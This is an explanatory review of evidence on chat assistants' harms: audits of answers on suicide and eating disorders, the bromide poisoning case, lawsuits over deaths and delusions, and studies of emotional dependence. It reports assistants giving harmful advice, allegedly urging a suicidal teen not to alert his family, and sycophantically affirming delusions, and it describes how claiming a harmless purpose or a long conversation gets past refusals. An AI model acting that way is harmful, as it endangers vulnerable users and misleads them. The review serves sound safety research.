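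As the experts would want, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three models directly answered the very-high-risk ones. Between those extremes, the models didn't meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another, and ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions bearing on how lethal a means of suicide is. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, rate this as the most robust evidence of its kind. Gemini was far less likely than the others to answer directly, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer, because a direct answer about suicide statistics does no harm, and a person in trouble may need more than a refusal.

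Elbarbary and colleagues also describe how early models judged suicide risk in written case descriptions. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt. GPT-4 estimated that risk about as well as professionals did, though it overestimated suicidal thoughts. On this task, then, a newer model quickly corrected much of the problem. Another team tested 29 commercial chatbots built for mental health, and none responded adequately to a suicidal crisis.

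### The man who ate bromide

Audits measure what a model writes, so they can't show whether anyone acts on it. Evidence of that comes from individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the doctors who treated the patient, describes one of the best documented.

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily. The cause was bromide poisoning, or bromism, which doctors often saw in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood held 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after discharge.

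He said he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet, but could find only advice on cutting down sodium. After consulting ChatGPT, where he said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The doctors add that the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning.

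The medical evidence in this case is solid, but the doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They infer from the dates that he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. That answer is defensible as chemistry. Nothing in the record shows that ChatGPT told the man to eat bromide, or that he had told it he was planning his meals.

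ChatGPT probably gave him an idea that his other reading had not, without first asking the question that a doctor or pharmacist would have asked. The other causes were his own plan and an easy online purchase. When Live Science asked for comment for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which say that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but few people read such terms before asking a question like his.

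### Why refusals failed

An assistant learns to refuse through training, as it learns its other behavior, so it has to generalize from the requests it was trained to decline to new ones. It can therefore decline a blunt request but accept the same request in milder words.

People in distress often speak indirectly without trying to fool the system. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, who invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. When the user used the code again later, Ash's separate safety filter missed it, but the conversational model, which had more of the context, recognised it and offered crisis resources.

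Claiming a harmless purpose can get a model to answer because novelists, teachers and worried friends do ask about self-harm, and the model can't check who is asking. In its 2025 test, CCDH got past refusals just by saying that the answer was for somebody else or for educational use. Stamatis and colleagues measured this effect on newer models by asking each of CCDH's questions plainly and then with a short claim of a harmless purpose. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers without and with the claim.

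| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12 → 13 | 18 → 34 | 31 → 45 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 → 54 | 58 → 83 | 54 → 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29 → 23 | 54 → 52 | 45 → 43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13 → 30 | 35 → 80 | 4 → 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 → 11 | 40 → 54 | 20 → 36 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 → 58 | 38 → 91 | 25 → 78 |

The claim made a huge difference to Kimi K2's rates and almost none to GPT-5.2's, which fell slightly. So developers can train a model not to be swayed by a claim it can't verify. However, GPT-5.2's rates were already fairly high without the claim.

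Long conversations are a third weak point. Replying to CCDH's 2025 report, OpenAI said that some conversations start out harmless and turn to more sensitive topics, according to Value The Markets' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*. A model predicts each reply from everything that came before it. After a hundred friendly messages, a request that would have looked alarming at the start may look like a small next step, and an earlier warning sign is only a small part of the text. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that models differ in how much they degrade over long conversations and that later models do much better. Most of the audits above used single questions, so they would have missed this failure.

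Developers have also deliberately moved away from flat refusals. GPT-5 came with a method called safe completion, which aims for the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. This helps people with good reasons to ask, such as a worried parent or a novelist. But when the model misjudges the limits, it gives the kind of answer that CCDH and the Associated Press described: a warning followed by harmful content.

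### What the percentages leave out

All of these rates depend on the questions asked. CCDH was looking for failures, so its 53% is the share of harmful answers to 60 chosen prompts. The share of ordinary conversations that go wrong must be far smaller. This is a fair objection to the headlines but a weaker one to the tests, because deliberately trying to cause failures is a reasonable way to test safety, and the forum posts that CCDH found suggest that real people ask such questions.

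Reading a random sample of real conversations would give a better estimate of the rate. Stamatis and colleagues did this for Slingshot AI's chatbot, Ash. Clinicians read 600 conversations and found six that touched on suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. Six cases are too few to show that it always does, and four of the study's six authors work for Slingshot AI. But only a company that holds the conversations can allow such a check, and outside auditors had no such access to ChatGPT conversations.

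A web search would surely turn up some of the same material, and CCDH didn't run the prompts from either audit through a search engine for comparison, so the audits don't show how much danger ChatGPT added. But Ayers and colleagues point out that a search returns many results for the reader to weigh, while an assistant gives a single answer, which may give its maker a greater duty to get that answer right. A search engine also doesn't write a diet plan around one girl's weight or offer to continue, whereas 47% of the harmful answers in CCDH's bulk test came with a suggested follow-up.

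Some audits found good answers to most questions, and these don't contradict the bad results. *A Comparative Evaluation of Three Large Language Models for Parent‐Centered Questions* (Yeşilkaya, Keleş and colleagues, 2026) put 20 parents' questions about anorexia to GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* summarises the answers as generally accurate. GPT-4o, which also failed CCDH's test, could give a mother sound advice on helping her daughter and still advise the daughter on hiding her eating from her mother.

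### Had the rates fallen by 2026?

Rates of harmful advice fell on the bluntest tests, but not clearly on the others. CCDH repeated part of its work in October 2025 with 120 prompts. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers and the older GPT-4o gave 52. With so few prompts, that gap could be chance. But GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of its answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, which is too large a difference to be chance.

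The table from Stamatis and colleagues allows a fairer comparison over time, because one team put the same questions to successive models. Harmful answers rose sharply from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and fell only partway back in GPT-5.2. On the RAND questions, GPT-5 directly answered high-risk questions 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, while DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. GPT-5.1 also directly answered one very-high-risk question 81% of the time, although the models in the 2024 audit had declined every question in that category.

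Safety improved in other areas. All six models passed nearly every item in two older tests, one of plainly dangerous requests and the other of attempts to persuade a model to comply over several messages. The remaining failures are mostly on ambiguous questions, which could come from a student or from someone at risk.

These figures also have weaknesses. Slingshot AI sells a rival product, which scored far better than the others in the company's own comparison. Stamatis and colleagues also tested the general models through the API, without a consumer app's instructions and filters, and had an AI judge label the answers. Averaged over the three topics, the judge labelled about 20% of GPT-5's answers harmful, whereas CCDH's staff had labelled 53% harmful on a somewhat different set of prompts. In an earlier RAND study, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses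 to Suicidal Ideation*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all tended to rate replies to suicidal people more favourably than human experts did. If the newer judge is also too lenient, the true rates are higher. The differences between models are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

The closest thing to a test of current products in long conversations is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI. A language model played six people in a suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model flagged harmful behaviour by the chatbots, such as affirming hopelessness or standing in for professional care. Claude Sonnet 5 received five or more flags in 10% of its conversations, GPT-5.5 in 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36% and Grok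 4.3 in 83%. Grok was about as bad as the companion apps in the same test. Even Claude and GPT-5.5 received at least one flag in nearly half their conversations.

Liao and colleagues didn't run any 2023 models through the same conversations, so their results can't show a fall in harmful responses. Products on the market at the same time differed about eightfold, which is hard to attribute to the limits of the technology. Grok detected the danger in 85% of its conversations but still responded harmfully in most of them, so detecting a crisis doesn't ensure a safe response. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured GPT-5.5. Six experts approved the definitions of harm, but not the individual labels.

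Evidence from teenagers' ChatGPT accounts gives no clearer sign that harmful advice declined steadily. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, draws on more than 4,000 prompts that its testers sent before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers that August. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual role play, but some other protections worked less well after the launch.

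## Did chat assistants contribute to deaths and delusions?

Since 2023, families and former users have blamed chatbots for suicides, a killing and a number of psychotic episodes. Each case raises three separate questions: did the chatbot behave badly, did its behaviour cause the outcome, and is the company legally liable? A transcript can go a long way towards answering the question about behaviour. Causation is much harder to establish, and lawsuits often end without settling it. By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided it in any of the cases below. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988, and many other countries have similar lines.)

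Of the three products in the four best-known cases, only ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant.

| Case | Product | General-purpose assistant? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, 2023 | Chai | No, companion app | No lawsuit reported |
| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | Character.AI | No, companion app | Settled in principle, January 2026 |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | ChatGPT | Yes | Pending in California state court |
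| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | ChatGPT | Yes | One state and one federal suit, both pending |

### Two deaths linked to companion apps

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks confiding in a persona on Chai. His widow said that fear of climate change had come to dominate his life. She said the persona told him it loved him and did not discourage him when he talked of sacrificing himself to save the planet. Chai responded by adding a crisis message for users who mention suicide. Thomas Rianlan, one of its founders, said it would be wrong to blame the underlying open-source model, because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional, fun and engaging. This is probably the death that Marcus mentioned to senators that May. The public evidence is mostly the widow's account and the chat excerpts she shared.

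Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that he had been struggling with his mental health and had had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI persona based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October. The founders had built chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in 2024. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers in these cases, the founders left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had developed. If that is right, Google's caution did not keep this kind of product from the public for long.

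Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as free speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead but dismissed claims of intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Setzer's death.

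That claim will go to trial only if a settlement falls through. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and several others, including one about a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

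### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework. He died by suicide in April 2025, on the day Altman told the TED audience that the stakes were still relatively low. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August.

Adam's family alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant, drew him away from them, discussed methods of suicide with him and validated his plans. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, but the company never stopped the conversations. They also allege that OpenAI already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

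OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Both counts could be correct, and they may overlap, since a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. Neither count is good evidence of the quality of the replies.

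The individual messages that Raine quoted to the Senate are more informative. When Adam said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only the side Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything. When Adam wanted to leave a sign that might lead his family to intervene, ChatGPT urged him not to, though a counsellor would have tried to involve them. If these quotations are accurate and the surrounding messages don't change their meaning, ChatGPT behaved very badly, however many times it also recommended a helpline.

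Whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT is a different question. His father told senators ChatGPT had radically changed Adam's thinking within months. But he also said the family had no idea Adam was suicidal, so it is hard for them to know how he was doing before those months.

### The deaths of Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Over the previous months he had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. Both estates have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him.

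Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, has published an excerpt in which ChatGPT called him a "brother in the Light". It told him that out of a thousand people walking down a street, he alone would notice a certain object and trace it to a divine instruction. The assistant was clearly elaborating on a delusion when it should have questioned it. Some of the evidence comes from conversations that Soelberg chose to post on social media, and lawyers selected the other excerpts.

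OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress. The estate claims that the deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT. But according to Hagens Berman's own account, Soelberg's mental health began to decline in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT existed, and he went through a divorce, drank unsafely and showed suicidal behaviour. This history is consistent with an illness that was worsening anyway, but also with a long illness that became lethal only after something new aggravated it.

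First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in California state court over her killing. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the Lyons case under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which sometimes lets a federal judge defer to a similar state case.

Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that the state case might not resolve the federal one, because a chatbot could encourage violence against others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he also accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. Hagens Berman accurately describes the outcome as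 "Motion to Dismiss Denied", but Seeborg decided only whether a federal court should hear the case now, not whether ChatGPT was defective or caused a death. Judge William Orrick has since taken over the case, and the firm's timeline listed no later ruling as of late November.

### The coordinated California cases

Most of the other suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 of them as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431) in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February. Coordination puts similar suits from different counties under one judge for evidence-gathering and pretrial motions, but each can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gives a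 count of 13, which probably includes a suit that Murphy left out because he had no evidence of proper notice.

The proceeding is still at an early stage. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also names Microsoft as a defendant.

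In November 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned to coordinate eight suits. Five concern people who died, aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, survived and say that ChatGPT led them into delusions. All eight suits allege that GPT-4o caused harm in or after April 2025.

The petition is advocacy, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions, and the petitioners had to show that the cases were alike. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people, although this is not an established diagnosis and Matthew Raine's testimony doesn't describe his son as delusional. It also gives two different ages for one of the dead.

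GPT-4o ran ChatGPT when the service had about 700 million weekly users, so it would figure in most complaints from that period even if it were no worse than other models. The eight cases involving it could therefore reflect how widely it was used, though they could also mean that it was unusually dangerous.

None of the eight suits concerns ChatGPT as OpenAI first released it. A defender of early release could argue that this is because the first models were fairly harmless, but it may also be because the first ChatGPT had far fewer users and no memory of past chats, and lawyers had not yet begun to look for such cases. After the Belgian death, two years before Adam Raine died, every developer also had a public warning that a long and agreeable conversation might harm a vulnerable person. OpenAI could fairly have replied in 2023 that Chai was a different kind of product, but that answer grew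 weaker as people began to use ChatGPT for companionship too.

One of the coordinated suits, over the death of Joshua Enneking, criticises a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and "learning from what happens", according to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs.

### The suits of late 2026

Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits on 14 October 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, mainly over its claims that ChatGPT was safe.

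Tech Justice Law (2026) describes three of the private suits. Mathias Habib, who was 15, died by suicide after three months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that life was suffering. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Hill longed to contact a dead loved one, and Works wanted a reliable source of information.

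Habib's case could matter a great deal for causation because his lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI can't easily blame an earlier illness. But a teenager can hide suicidal thoughts for a long time, as the Raines found out, so Habib could have had a problem that nobody had noticed.

A suit filed later that month alleges a more direct physical cause. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Doctors know much more about the effects of coming off such a drug than about how a conversation affects someone's will to live. If the transcript contains the schedule and she followed it, her parents may find causation easier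 to prove than the families in the suicide cases.

According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, a lawsuit filed in November alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan his murder.

### How an assistant could strengthen a false belief

The proposed mechanism begins with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user, which training on human approval can encourage. Suppose a man tells a sycophantic assistant that his neighbours may be watching him. It treats the idea as reasonable and suggests signs to look for. He finds a few, reports back, and states the belief more firmly.

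The conversation itself then makes agreement more likely. The model predicts its next reply from text in which both parties now accept that the neighbours are watching. The natural continuation is for both to keep accepting it, much as a novel usually keeps its premise to the end.

If the man opened a new chat with no memory and asked the same thing, he might get a more sensible answer. Memory makes this less likely, because it can carry the belief and its supporting details into every later conversation. Long sessions also leave less time for friends who might disagree, and they can cause sleep loss, a known trigger for mania and psychosis.

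Repeated agreement could quickly mislead even a fairly careful person. Suppose someone puts the odds that a belief is true at 1 to 1,000, and an honest adviser is twice as likely to agree if the belief is true as if it is false. Each independent adviser who agrees should then double the odds, so ten would bring them to about even (2¹⁰ is 1,024). But an assistant that agrees whether or not the belief is true provides no evidence, so after ten agreements the odds should still be 1 to 1,000. A person who counts those agreements as ten independent, honest opinions would wrongly put the odds at about even.

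This mechanism doesn't make delusions inevitable, and a language model can weaken false beliefs when people set it up to challenge those beliefs. In an experiment published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary chats.

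### What clinicians have found

Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco published one of the best-documented cases in 2025. Their patient, a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania, came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Pierre's team could read her chat logs, unlike the doctors in the bromide case. The chatbot had encouraged her belief and assured her that she wasn't crazy.

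She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later she became psychotic again, after stopping that medication, resuming prescription stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Stimulants can contribute to psychosis, and she had also been short of sleep before the first episode. The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot did, but its effect can't be separated from those of the other factors.

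Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London gathered more than a dozen reported cases in 2025. They found delusions, but little sign of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often come with a psychotic illness. This might point to a distinctive problem, or it might reflect the team's reliance on press reports, since journalists are not trained to look for disordered thinking.

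Researchers in Denmark, including the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians wrote these notes during treatment, so the evidence doesn't come from lawyers or newspapers. But clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. And a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about a delusion doesn't show that the delusion would otherwise have faded. Østergaard had warned in a 2023 editorial, well before most of the lawsuits, that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis.

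Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford analysed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. In longer conversations, the chatbots were more likely to describe themselves as sentient or express romantic interest. The researchers acknowledged that such talk might keep people chatting, or that long conversations might produce it.

None of this research has a comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without harm or didn't use them at all. Without one, researchers can't rule out that the illness caused the heavy use. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep less, talk more and find deep meaning in ordinary remarks, and a chatbot is available at any hour. A stronger study would recruit people at risk of psychosis, record their chatbot use before any episode, and follow them to see who became ill.

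### Can a single case prove causation?

Even a good study of this kind would leave doubt about any individual case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 people in severe distress die by suicide in a given period without a chatbot, and 12 in 100,000 do with one. The chatbot then accounts for 2 of the 12 deaths, so based on these rates alone, the chance that it caused a particular one of them is one in six.

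If a product multiplies a risk by R and never protects anyone, the chance that it caused a given case of harm among its users is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. US courts have sometimes used doubling as a rule of thumb in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. Nobody knows R for ChatGPT. Altman's estimate that perhaps 1,500 people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves can't be used to work it out, because it counts people who did both, whether or not the conversations led to the deaths.

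An overall suicide rate can also hide harm. If an assistant prevents five suicides and contributes to five others, the rate doesn't change and R is 1, but the families of the five people who died would still be right to blame the assistant.

Evidence about the individual can move the estimate well away from the average. An earlier illness usually lowers it, because it offers another explanation. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Bipolar disorder can lead to delusions and suicide attempts without any chatbot. But a person who is already ill may also be more vulnerable to a chatbot's influence, so an earlier illness doesn't rule out a large contribution from ChatGPT.

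Transcripts can raise the estimate, particularly if they show someone hesitating and the assistant arguing against getting help. But each side quotes the passages that suit it, and even a complete log leaves out conversations with friends and thoughts the person never wrote down. The coordinated cases should at least produce fuller records. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question about 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of data, which could show what the company's monitoring detected and what staff did about it.

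Public cases are a skewed sample because lawyers take the ones they think they can win. But the same kind of behaviour appears in complaints from different families and in logs that independent doctors have read, and it could plausibly do harm. It would be surprising if ChatGPT had contributed to none of these deaths or psychotic episodes, though no single case has yet established that it did.

### From causation to liability

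California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the coordinated suits apply traditional product-liability theories to a new technology. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's design is unreasonably dangerous and that OpenAI failed to warn users. Some also allege that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, cutting months of safety work to a week.

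The failure-to-warn claims depend largely on what OpenAI knew or should have known. Seeborg pointed out that a company might have known about a risk of suicide without knowing about a risk of violence to others. In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves others of liability, with exceptions that the families will try to use. OpenAI could therefore escape liability for a death even if ChatGPT contributed to it.

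In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May. The emergency order did not require Kahn to decide whether ChatGPT had caused the delusions.

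## Did people become dependent on general-purpose assistants, or mainly on companion apps?

Far more people grow fond of a chatbot than suffer the severe harms at issue in the lawsuits, and some may come to rely on it in place of friends and family. Companion apps sell this kind of attachment, but most people who go to AI for comfort use general-purpose assistants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

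Those figures measure use, which can be harmless. Emotional dependence (or emotional reliance) is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other relationships or harms the user's wellbeing. Someone who chats with ChatGPT every evening, enjoys it and still sees friends is not dependent in this sense.

Researchers mostly measure dependence and loneliness with questionnaires. The best-known trial used four:

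- **ULS-8**, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale, has eight items scored from 1 to 4.
- **LSNS-6**, the Lubben Social Network Scale, has six questions about how many relatives and friends a person sees and can turn to, scored from 0 to 5.
- **ADS-9**, the Affective Dependence Scale, has nine items scored from 1 to 5. Psychologists developed it to study dependence on other people.
- **PCUS**, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, runs from 1 to 5 in the trial. It covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, trouble controlling use, lost sleep and hiding use from others.

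A student who can't stop using ChatGPT for essays may score high on problematic use without feeling attached to it.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the trial together. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the assistant for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The 981 people who finished received $100 each.

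Each person was randomly assigned one of three modes of talking to ChatGPT and one of three types of conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The modes were text, a neutral voice with a professional and distant manner, and an engaging voice that was warmer than ChatGPT's default. For the conversations, people in the personal group got prompts such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory, people in the non-personal group got prompts about practical matters such as budgeting, and people in the open-ended group chose their own subjects.

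In the current version of their paper, revised in October 2025, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes. By a rough calculation, comparing two modes with about 327 people in each gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for starting scores should raise that chance. So voice or topic probably didn't make a large difference within four weeks, but the study could have missed a small one.

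The first version, from March 2025, had sounded more positive about voice. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises its finding that people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after the researchers controlled for time spent with the model. That adjustment is risky because the assigned mode can itself change how long people talk. Suppose the engaging voice keeps people talking for twenty minutes when they would otherwise have stopped after five. Comparing twenty-minute voice users with twenty-minute text users then means comparing people whom the voice drew in with people who were keen enough to type for that long anyway, so the two groups differ even though the modes were assigned at random.

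One effect of assignment did appear, in a question outside the four main outcomes. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report these changes:

| Assigned conversations | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
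| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

This is the best evidence that a general-purpose assistant can change whom people want to confide in, because the comparison is randomised and the accounts ran ordinary GPT-4o with no instruction to act as an emotional supporter. However, the finding is about stated preferences rather than behaviour, and people may have become more willing to confide in ChatGPT simply because the study had them practise.

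Shi and colleagues think many people come to depend on general-purpose assistants by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a sympathetic reply. After that, they see the assistant as somewhere to turn when something goes wrong.

### Why heavy use is weaker evidence

In the trial, people who spent more time using ChatGPT tended to end the month lonelier, socialise less, and report more dependence and problematic use. In the groups with the heaviest use, the fall in socialising and the rise in dependence were statistically significant.

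The researchers randomly assigned the mode and the topic, but participants chose how long they used ChatGPT. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, even in things nobody measured, whereas people who choose to use ChatGPT more may differ from those who use it less. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, even if the talking had no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't account for this, because the break-up came later.

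Participants were also less lonely on average by the end, and socialised less. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, since every group used it and there was no comparison group. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and if those who felt uneasy about the conversations dropped out, the remaining participants would look healthier than the full group. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any attachment that formed in the first few days became part of the baseline.

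### What ChatGPT's own logs showed

Five minutes a day is a short time. To study how people used ChatGPT when they weren't paid to, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations. The classifiers looked for signs of emotional content, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name.

The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT in real time. They compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had ranked among its top 1,000 users by number of messages on at least one day of the study. Power users showed more of every emotional sign, and more than twice as much of some.

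Even among about 6,000 power users, most showed a given sign rarely or never. The emotional conversations were concentrated among the top tenth of users, a few of whom showed such signs in more than half of their chats. Over time, most users stayed about as emotional or became less so, while a small group became more emotional. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

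These results are consistent with strong attachment to an assistant being rare, though ChatGPT has so many users that even a rare problem affects many people. Researchers can't tell from the logs how many of the heaviest users were dependent, because a classifier can detect affection in a transcript but not whether the person has stopped calling friends. OpenAI staff led this analysis.

### Attachment can grow without measurable harm

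For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study led from Microsoft, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 kept using technology as usual. In the first group, attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points, and the share who found it empathetic also rose sharply.

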